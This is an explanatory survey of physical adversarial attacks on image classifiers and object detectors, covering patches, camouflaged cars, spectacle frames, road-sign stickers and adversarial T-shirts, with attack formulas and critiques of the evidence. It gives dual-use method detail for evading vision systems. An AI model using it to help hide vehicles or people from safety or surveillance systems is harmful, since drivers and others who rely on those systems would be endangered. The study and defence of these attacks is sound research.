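# Physical-world adversarial attacks on image classifiers, reliance on texture and colour, and the reliability of military targeting

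## How image recognition models work and what an adversarial example is

Image recognition models are programs that name what is in a picture. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras, satellite analysts and some military drones rely on them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause such a model to make a mistake. Researchers call it a physical attack when the alteration is in the scene itself, such as a printed sheet, a patterned jacket or a coat of paint.

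Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, tested an adversarial example on a full-sized car by wrapping a Peugeot 307 sedan in matte film with a pattern computed to confuse a vehicle detector. Anyone standing next to it could still see that it was a car, but YOLOv5, a widely used detection program, missed it in 17.0% of cases, up from 3.9% before the wrapping. In pictures from a drone overhead, YOLOv5 returned the label "snowboard", and other programs returned "bottle" and "cell phone". The study compared the wrap only with the car's ordinary paintwork, so some of the increase in misses may be due to the oddness of any bold wrap. In computer simulation, the camouflage had raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 29% to 60%, an increase more than twice as large in percentage points as the one on the real car.

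Researchers interpret results like these in four ways. Some see the attacks as a practical threat, since a print shop can now produce a pattern that hides a vehicle from a machine. Others see the pattern as only a symptom of a deeper weakness, which is that models rely on surface texture and colour where people rely on shape. Sceptics of the attacks reply that they matter little outside the laboratory (YOLOv5 still found the Peugeot 83% of the time). Sceptics of the texture explanation think it is overstated, because models also use outlines and parts. Di and colleagues suspect that the model recognised the car by its silhouette, wheels and windows when the camouflage failed. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a camera image to the label "car".

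### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier takes in these numbers and returns a score for each class in a fixed set.

For years the standard design was the convolutional neural network. Its building block is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the program multiplies every pixel value under the grid by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left half and equally negative weights on its right half detects one kind of edge, because the total is large where a light area lies to the left of a dark one and close to zero on a plain wall.

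*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) lists the layers of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, so each has 363 weights. The second layer applies its own filters to the 96 maps of totals the first produces, and three more convolutional layers follow. Each layer draws on a wider area of the image than the one before, so later layers can combine edges and spots of colour into a wheel arch or a stretch of tyre tread. The last three layers combine these features from the whole image and produce 1,000 scores, one per class. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

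A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. In every layer it updates each tile's list with a weighted mixture of the lists from all the tiles, computing the weights afresh for each image. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect one another from the first layer on, whereas in a convolutional network influence spreads outward layer by layer. Di and colleagues suggest this is probably why their camouflage raised the miss rate of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, by only 2.5 percentage points. That is a guess, and their own drone pictures don't fit it well, because DETR, another transformer-based detector, was among the programs that returned "cell phone".

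A drone must locate objects as well as identify them, and one image may contain thirty. An object detector therefore draws a box around each object it identifies. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a detector named YOLOv3, which lays three grids of different fineness over the image. For each grid cell, it proposes three boxes, each with an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain an object. This produces thousands of boxes per image. The detector discards every box below a chosen confidence threshold and, where the remaining boxes overlap heavily, keeps the one with the highest score.

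Whether a fall in score counts as a missed detection depends on the threshold. In tests by Du and colleagues, one car viewed from the tenth floor of a building scored 0.914, but only 0.288 with patterned strips on the ground around it. Their threshold was 0.5, so the car counted as missed. At 0.25, the threshold Di and colleagues chose for their own detectors, it would still have counted as detected. An operator can lower the threshold but will get more false alarms. Papers report both falls in score and missed vehicles, which are different findings. In one photograph of the wrapped Peugeot, the confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which would change nothing for the person using the system. Researchers usually measure misses and misclassifications by the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct results that become wrong under attack.

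### The gradient, for training and for attack

An image recognition model learns its weights during training rather than having developers write them by hand. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium told the broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that developers feed in a very large number of labelled images, and the algorithm learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label.

Training starts with random weights. For each training image, the program computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Researchers write it J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, x for the image and y for the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights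 a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats the process with the next batch of images, many times over. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss and has no built-in preference for outlines over surface texture. Researchers disagree about which features networks have learned to use.

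The same backward pass can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, with the weights held fixed. This gradient contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. It is of little use to the developer, but an attacker can use it to find which pixels to change, and in which direction, to make the model's answer worse.

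### The discovery

Spammers had already been evading learned email filters since at least 2004 by padding their messages with harmless words. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that very small changes to an image could deceive a neural network. For a given photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within the valid range. The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they used an optimisation routine to approximate it. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the average alteration was only 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another network no longer recognised altered pictures of cars as cars.

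Two experiments with handwritten digits have proved more important than the ostrich images. In one, the team added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about sixteen times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. The other experiment tested transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another. The team trained networks on separate halves of the data and showed each one the digits altered to fool the other. At the original strength, the error rate was only 5.9%. When the team made the alterations more than half again as strong, one network got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with less than 3% for random noise of equal strength.

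A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an explanation that needs little more than multiplication. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image is greyscale and 100 pixels square, so it has n = 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of m = 0.01, that a total above zero means "truck", and that a photograph of a truck scores +0.6.

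The attacker may change each pixel by no more than ε = 0.01, too little for the eye to pick up. Wherever the weight is positive the attacker darkens the pixel by 0.01, and wherever it is negative brightens it by 0.01. Each change moves the total by about 0.0001, which is nothing. But all ten thousand push the same way, and together they move it by

ε × m × n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

The score drops from +0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer recognises the truck. If the attacker had brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, leaving a typical shift of around 0.01. This is why heavy noise had so little effect on the digits. More pixels also make the model easier to fool, because with weights of the same size, an image with four times as many pixels gives the attacker four times the shift.

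A deep network is not one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that over short distances it behaves nearly enough like one, because designers build networks from almost linear parts that are easy to train. The gradient with respect to the image then plays the role of the weights, and this gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change added to the image and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. "Sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down. Values outside the valid range, 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, must then be clipped back into it, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

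One such step raised a simple classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The ε was 0.25, which makes the change plainly visible, though people could still read the digits. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph. The main evidence for the linear explanation is that such a crude step works so often. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show which features of an image the step exploits.

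### Out of the file and into the street

A digital attack edits pixel values after the camera has captured the image, so it assumes that the attacker can access the images. A physical attack changes the object or its surroundings before the camera captures them. It can also place something in front of the lens, as *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) points out. Changes of one part in a hundred are hard for a camera to capture, so physical attackers mostly don't try to make their changes invisible. Instead, they change a limited area as much as they like. An adversarial patch is a printed area with a pattern computed to change a model's output wherever the patch appears in view. Adversarial camouflage covers most of an object's surface and has to work from many angles. Attackers compute these patterns to work on average over many simulated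 viewing conditions, a technique known as expectation over transformation.

Papers in this field usually set out a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, where the attacker can see the model's internals and so compute gradients directly, and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Du and colleagues assume a white box, arguing that a detector may come from open-source code and that a defender should know the worst case. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, make the same assumption and describe their results as an upper bound.

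An army painting its trucks would seldom have that access to the enemy's software. If it had a copy of the model, it could query that copy repeatedly. Otherwise, it could build the pattern on another model and hope that it transferred. The Peugeot's pattern came from work on YOLOv3, and it transferred unevenly. It raised the miss rate by 13 percentage points for YOLOv5, 6 for YOLOv8 and 3 for YOLO11. SSD and Faster R-CNN, two detectors with other designs, missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the bare one. Di and colleagues photographed the car with and without the wrap about a week apart, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

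Attacks also differ in their goals. To hide an object, an attack only has to stop the model from giving the right answer. Woo and Lee, and Du and colleagues, both try to do this by lowering the highest objectness score in the image. Making an object look like a specific other thing is more demanding, because the model has to give one chosen wrong answer. In face recognition, Wei and colleagues call these two goals dodging and impersonation. Different detectors gave the Peugeot different wrong labels, including "snowboard", which suggests that nobody chose them.

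Some misleading paint jobs are designed without gradients. In June 2026 Russian trucks appeared with white zebra stripes or swirls over dark green. The patterns extend even to the wheels and tyres, according to Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks unlike the images the classifier was trained on. This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift. Snow or an unfamiliar vehicle can also cause it, and an army can cause it deliberately while knowing very little about the model.

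A computed pattern is more delicate, and it can be altered at several stages before it reaches the model. The first is printing, because inks cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours their printer could produce, and then computed vehicle decals from those colours alone. In simulated aerial images, this restriction weakened the attack on three models and strengthened it on three others.

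The pattern also has to suit the surface, since a decal must fit on a flat panel and a full wrap must bend. Di and colleagues had to stretch and crop a texture made for a different car and enlarge it from 1:24 scale, and they chose matte film to reduce glare. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered, so the viewing angle matters, because a camera on the ground records all of those parts while a drone overhead records mostly patterned roof. Towards evening, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in only 7.6% of cases, and Di and colleagues think the dim light kept the camera from recording the finer parts of the pattern. Wei and colleagues note that the lens and the sensor's own processing also shift colours and shapes.

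Distance may be the hardest of these problems to overcome, because better ink or film won't help. Shrestha and colleagues calculate its effect on a decal two metres wide, computed as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells. From the height they consider, each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal is about 36 pixels across. Each pixel averages about seven cells of the pattern along every row, and any finer detail is lost before the model runs.

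## The case that printed objects can fool image classifiers

Before 2016, researchers did not know whether any adversarial example would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Five experiments published in 2016 and 2017 provided evidence that some would. The models they fooled are long out of date, but the methods are still in use.

### Photographs of printed pictures

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the simplest such test. They took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed an adversarial version of each one for Inception v3, a convolutional network, without adjusting the alterations to withstand printing or photographing. They printed the clean and altered versions on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone. A program used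 QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out each picture, and the team ran the cropped pictures through Inception.

They compared three ways of computing the change, none of which altered any colour value by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The first was a single step of the fast gradient sign method. The second took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. The third also took small steps, but towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

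On the original files, the third method, least-likely-class, was by far the strongest. At the full strength of 16, it cut the model's accuracy to 1.0%, while the single step cut it to 36.3%. Once the pictures were photographed, the single step was the stronger of the two, with accuracy at 36.4% compared with 60.0% for the least-likely-class method. On clean pictures photographed in the same way, the model scored 79.8% and 71.1% in those two runs, respectively.

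Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly once they are photographed. It was 12.5% for the single-step method and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. They think the second rate is higher because that method's many small steps produce a delicate pattern that depends on exact pixel values. They also tested 1,000 images without printing or photographing them, and the results fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the first two methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, undid up to 80 to 90% of the attacks made in many steps.

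An attacker can also choose which picture to use. When the team kept only pictures that the model classified correctly when clean and confidently misclassified when altered, the model got 5.1% of the photographs right under the single-step attack, against 81.8% for the clean versions. But the same selection made the least-likely-class attack less effective. The model got 87.5% of those photographs right, perhaps because the most confident errors depended on the most delicate patterns.

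Kurakin and colleagues also concluded that their success rates were a lower bound, because their patterns took no account of the camera and an attacker who planned for it should do better. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed and photographed the pictures after every step of the attack and used the model's response to the photograph to choose the next step. Nobody can compute a gradient through a printer, so they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same spot in the photograph. The network correctly classified five of the six unaltered prints, three after an ordinary attack and none after the adapted one, with changes of at most 4 out of 255 in both attacks. The sample was very small, and the attacker had access to the printer, the camera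 and the model.

### Spectacle frames and printable colours

Showing a printed sheet to a phone is a poor test of whether a wearable disguise would work. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) looked for a pattern that a person could wear to fool a face recognition system. In digital tests, they made a network misidentify every face they tried by changing the facial pixels by an average of 1.7 out of 255. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would obscure changes that small.

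So they gave up subtlety and confined the pattern to the front of a pair of spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the image, where they could change the colours as much as they liked. They printed the fronts on glossy paper for about 22 cents each and stuck them to real glasses. To compute the colouring r, they minimised a sum of three terms:

Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term sums the classification loss over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. The program also shifted and tilted the frames a little at each step, because glasses slip. TV stands for total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras tend to lose such differences. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the second and third terms.

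NPS is the non-printability score. For one pixel with colour p̂, and a set P of colours that the printer can produce, it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, taken over all p in P.

For each pixel, the program multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and every printable colour. Suppose a printer could make only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.8 matches a printable grey, so it scores 0.6 × 0 = 0. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a white pixel of 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Minimising the total over all pixels therefore moves the pattern's colours towards those the printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues found the printable colours by printing a large palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative shades.

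Three of the researchers wore the glasses. The team tested them on two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. All three wearers dodged recognition by the larger network in every photograph. Their success rates against the smaller one were 100%, 97% and 80%. The wearer with the lowest rate had no success until the team enlarged his frames to a tenth of the image. The team suspects this was because he was the only person in the training data who wore glasses.

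Impersonation succeeded less consistently. The smaller network classified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, and the larger one classified him as John Malkovich in all of them. The other two wearers each had one target they impersonated easily and one they matched in only about one photograph in six. A minimum confidence threshold reduced the Jovovich rate to 48% and the two weakest impersonations to zero, but the two that had worked in every photograph still did.

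The dodging results are weaker evidence than they look, because the team compared the patterned glasses with bare faces and not with ordinary printed frames of the same size. In tests on Face++, a commercial service whose workings the team could not see, randomly coloured glasses dodged recognition "immediately for several images", so some of the dodging may come from wearing any strange spectacles. The impersonations are harder to explain this way, since a random pattern has little chance of matching one chosen person out of 143. The team also achieved all four impersonations it attempted against Face++, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but only by editing image files.

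### Expectation over transformation

The spectacle frames had to work from the front, at a fixed distance, in a room without windows. An object on a table or by a road has to work from wherever the camera happens to be, and other researchers had found that adversarial images often stopped working after a small rotation or change of scale. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation to deal with this. The attacker looks for the colouring x′ that maximises

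E[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], where t is drawn from T.

Here x is the object's original colouring and T is the range of viewing conditions the attacker expects. Each t in T turns a colouring into the image a camera would record under one of those conditions. P(ŷ | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label ŷ for that image, and E is the average over all conditions in T. In the second term, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

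A program can't compute the exact average over infinitely many views, so it estimates the average from samples. It draws a batch of random conditions, each with its own camera distance, rotation, lighting, background and printing error. It renders the current pattern under each condition, runs the model on every rendering and averages the losses. Backpropagation through the model and the renderer then computes the gradient of that average with respect to the pattern. This works because, once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern. The program uses the gradient to adjust the pattern slightly, clips any colours outside the valid range, draws new conditions and repeats. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and, because rendering was slow, replaced as few as eight of them at each step.

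An invented pattern with two cells, a and b, illustrates what the averaging does. Each cell can take any value between −1 and 1, and the model recognises the object when its score is above 0. The score is 1 − 3a + b from one camera position and 1 + a − 3b from another. When both cells are 0, the score is 1 from either position, so the model recognises the object from both.

Suppose the attacker considers only the first view. Raising a and reducing b both lower the score, so the best pattern is a = 1, b = −1. The first score becomes 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, well below the threshold. But the score from the second position is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so the object is easier to recognise from there than it was with no pattern.

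The attacker can instead minimise the average of the two scores, which is 1 − a − b. The gradient is −1 for each cell, so the attacker raises both cells together. A step of 0.5 takes them to a = b = 0.5 and lowers both scores to 0. A second step takes them to their limit, a = b = 1, and lowers both scores to −1. The model now misses the object from both positions, but by a margin of 1, compared with 3 for the pattern made for one view. If glare or faded ink added 2 to every score, the one-view pattern would still work in its own view, but the averaged pattern would fail in both.

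A third view can make the task impossible. If its score is 1 + a + b, hiding the object there requires a + b to be below −1, but hiding it from the first two views requires a + b to be above 1, so no pattern can do both. The best average over all three views is still at a = b = 1, which fails to hide the object from the third view, where the score is 3. Athalye and colleagues say that in real networks a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and that some ranges are too wide for any pattern.

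The method usually worked over the range of conditions the researchers chose. They computed 200 colourings for ten digital 3D models, and Inception v3 returned the chosen label in an average of 83.4% of simulated views. They then had two objects 3D-printed in full colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in 10.

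This comparison is better than the one with the spectacles because the team also printed the turtle and the baseball with their normal colouring, and the network recognised those every time. The altered versions had the same shapes, so the change in colouring alone caused the errors. When the network didn't return "rifle" for the turtle, it tended to return something close, such as "revolver" or "holster", so the pattern probably contained features that the network associates with guns in general.

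Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial objects were a practical concern for real systems. Their evidence, from two small objects and one fully known network, is too limited to support that conclusion, and they acknowledge that the method guarantees nothing outside the range of views the attacker chose. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) later tested patches from existing methods by adding them to 3D reconstructions of real scenes, made from photographs, and viewing each patch from many positions. An attack that succeeded from the view it was made for often failed outside a narrow range around it. Averaging over views widened that range, while the non-printability score mostly affected how well the pattern printed. Averaging is still a standard tool. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, uses it with random rotations, scales and brightness levels to attack road-sign classifiers.

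### One sticker for any scene

The turtle's colouring works only on that turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to cover the scene as well, and so arrived at a patch that an attacker could put next to anything. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A is an operation that rotates or rescales the patch according to t and pastes it at location l in photograph x. The average runs over photographs, locations and transformations together. Because the background changes with every sample, the pattern can't come to depend on any particular one. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and one person could compute a patch and share the file for others to print.

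In one demonstration, a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers laid a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They measured success rates digitally, by pasting patches of various sizes at random places in 400 photographs per size. To test whether patches would also work on a network they weren't designed for, the researchers developed some using four networks and tried them on a fifth. These patches needed to be considerably larger than those built for a known network and a single image.

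Brown and colleagues also pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. This is close to a size-matched control, and a demanding one, because the pasted object belonged to the target class. The photograph was much less effective than the computed patches, so covering part of the scene or adding a second object can't explain the patches' effect. However, they made this comparison only in image files. For printed patches, they gave a demonstration but no success rates. A printed patch had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app from another developer, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they had not restricted the patch to printable colours.

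According to Brown and colleagues, a sticker can outweigh everything else on the table because of how people label training images. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most prominent object. A computed patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined how adversarial patches fool ResNet-50. Digital patches covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet pictures. Its last convolutional layer produces a grid of local features, each of which can be read as favouring a particular class. Each feature draws on an area 483 pixels across, wider than the network's usual input image of 224 pixels. A small patch can therefore affect most of the features, although each gives much more weight to the centre of its area than to the edge.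 The patches raised the share of local features that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%.

Patches also work because the network averages these features, and an average doesn't limit how much one position can contribute. Imagine 100 positions, of which 96 favour "banana" by 1 point each and 4 favour "toaster" by 30 points each. The totals are 96 points for "banana" and 120 for "toaster", so the network answers "toaster". Xiang and colleagues found that patches tend to produce extremely large values of this kind for the wrong class.

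The position of the patch matters too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports a test of ten patches at closely spaced positions across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, in which some regions were consistently more vulnerable than others. Brown and colleagues placed theirs at random, so an attacker who can choose the spot may succeed more often than they reported. They didn't expect a toaster patch to overwhelm an object detector in the same way, because a detector judges each part of the image separately. Hiding people or vehicles from detectors took patches computed for that purpose.

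### Stickers on a road sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the attack outdoors to full-sized objects that matter for safety. They doubted that simulated views capture everything that happens to a real sign, so they averaged over photographs of road signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and added synthetic changes in cropping and brightness. They also used Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score.

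The team used a mask to confine the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, they first computed a pattern for the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few places. This showed where the network was most sensitive. They then recomputed the pattern within sticker shapes in those places. The stickers were black and white and looked like graffiti, which drivers often see on signs and ignore.

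The team built two sign classifiers. The first recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. They photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. With a full printed poster over the sign, the network classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases. Abstract stickers on a real sign also succeeded in all 15, and stickers spelling out words in 10. Then they filmed from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all of these frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. Against the second classifier, which the team trained mostly on German signs, new stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary cases and 87.5% of the video frames.

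The researchers counted a success only if the network read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, so a blurred or distant view could not inflate the figures. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the misreadings because the target was always one specific speed limit. However, the researchers didn't test random stickers of the same size, so we don't know how much a meaningless sticker would have harmed recognition.

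The attack sometimes succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the first network gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it as it had when they computed the pattern. When they cropped more loosely at random, the rate at which the sign was classified as the chosen label fell to 70% on the first network and 60% on the second. The networks still did not classify the sign as "Stop" in 90% and 100% of cases, and any misreading may be dangerous for a car approaching a junction.

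A car has to detect a sign before it can read it, and Lu and colleagues had objected in 2017 that detectors withstood such attacks. Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of this work. Evidence from real cars has since been mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader without access to its model. But Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car.

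### The conditions of the first tests

The five experiments answered a question that was open before 2016 by showing that a computed pattern can still fool a network after being printed on a cheap printer and photographed with an ordinary camera. Such a pattern can work over a wide range of angles and can make the network give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. How far these results apply to other settings depends on the conditions of each test.

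| Experiment | Physical object | Viewing conditions | Knowledge of the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Printed photographs | Hand-held phone, nearly head-on, indoors | Full, plus a demonstration on a phone app | Clean prints |
| Sharif and colleagues | Spectacle frames on three people | Fixed distance, windowless room, small changes of pose | Full | Bare faces |
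| Athalye and colleagues | One turtle, one baseball | 100 photographs of each, from many sides | Full | Same objects in normal colours |
| Brown and colleagues | Sticker on a table | Demonstration only | Full, plus a trial on a phone app | Toaster picture, in image files only |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop and turn signs, a microwave, a mug | Signs at 5 to 40 feet, and from a slow car | Full | Clean objects |

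Every success rate for a printed object in these five papers comes from an attacker who could see inside the network. The researchers reported only phone demonstrations and results from image files for models they had not used to build the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues showed that a printed picture of a washing machine could mislead an app running a different model, but they didn't measure how often. Eykholt and colleagues called the black-box case, in which the attacker can't see inside the network, an open question.

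The evidence on distance is also limited. The drive-by films began about 250 feet from the sign, but the team reported one overall rate for each film rather than a rate for each distance. Their indoor test suggests that distance can weaken the attack. The network classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a phone from every position up to 10 feet, but it recognised the microwave again at 15 feet, and at 20 feet it returned "phone" with a probability of only 0.31. None of the teams set out to test the attacks in rain, fog or darkness, or with a camera looking down from the air.

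All five also tested networks on a task that is easier to disrupt than the one most deployed systems perform. Someone had already framed the object, and the networks classified each image separately, without using their results from earlier images.

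## The case that patches, clothing and paint can hide people and vehicles

Surveillance cameras and drones mostly use object detectors, which search a whole image for objects without being told where to look. Since 2019, researchers have hidden people and vehicles from detectors with cardboard, T-shirts and patterned car bodies. The results support the view that these attacks are a practical threat, although most come from tests at short range in which the attacker had a copy of the detector.

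### Pushing every box below the threshold

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attacker has only one to change. A detector scores thousands of overlapping boxes, and several usually fit the same person. For example, three boxes around a pedestrian might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. Normally the detector keeps the 0.9 box and deletes the other two as duplicates. If a patch cuts the 0.9 to 0.3, the detector discards that box, keeps the 0.7 box and still reports a pedestrian. To hide the pedestrian, the patch must push all three scores below 0.5.

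Changes in a person's apparent size also make them harder to hide. A person walking towards a camera may go from 40 to 400 pixels tall in a few seconds. Different detection boxes fit the person at each size, and the pattern has to suppress all of them. The camera also records much less of the pattern's detail when the person is far away. Eykholt and colleagues avoided this problem in their road sign tests by cropping each photograph to the sign.

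Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, introduced a loss for hiding people that later researchers still use. For each image it takes the highest objectness score among all n boxes:

L_obj = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Lowering the maximum eventually lowers everything. In the example above, the program works on the 0.9 box until it drops below 0.7, then works on whichever box is now the highest, and so on until none of them passes the threshold. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, use the same loss and add a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels:

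L = α · L_TV + L_obj

L_TV is the total variation that Sharif and colleagues used for their spectacle frames, and α sets its weight in the loss. The program minimises the loss using expectation over transformation, pasting the patch onto many photographs of people.

The maximum depends on a single box, so each image contributes a gradient from only one box at a time. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, instead average the confidence of every box that the detector labels "person" above a cutoff. They also add two terms, one of which multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the person's true position, so the loss falls when confident boxes move off the person. This overlap (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

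The other term penalises overlap among the highest-scoring boxes. It also multiplies the boxes' confidence scores together, so minimising it pushes those scores down. This may be why the attack became weaker when Yan and colleagues left the term out. Leaving out either of the other terms also weakened it. They say that penalising overlap makes the boxes eliminate one another when the detector removes duplicates, but this is doubtful because duplicate removal always keeps the highest-scoring box, and spreading the boxes apart leaves fewer duplicates to remove.

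### From cardboard to clothing

Thys and colleagues printed their patch on cardboard for a person to hold in front of the body. They attacked YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector, with full access to the model. They demonstrated the patch physically but did not measure how often it worked. Bagley and colleagues later retested it by pasting it into photographs of people.

They measured the effect by average precision (AP), which combines the share of people that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all thresholds. They counted YOLOv2's results on the unaltered photographs as correct, so its AP there was 100% by definition. A patch of random pixels reduced AP to 92.2%, and the cardboard patch's pattern reduced it to 25.0%. Covering part of the person therefore accounts for about 8 points of the loss, and the computed pattern accounts for the other 67.

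Unlike cardboard, a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves, which distorts the pattern. Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, added this distortion to the simulated viewing conditions. They tracked how points on a real shirt moved while someone walked in it, then used a thin-plate spline to apply the same movements to each candidate pattern. A thin-plate spline is a formula for bending a flat sheet as smoothly as possible while moving a set of marked points to new positions. The program could then search for a pattern that worked on average over many recorded folds.

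The shirt had a 57% success rate in video of a real person wearing it, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*. That figure is a share of video frames, so the detector still found the wearer in about four frames out of ten. Whether this is enough to hide someone depends on how the system uses its detections. A system that raises an alarm after a single detection would probably catch the wearer within seconds.

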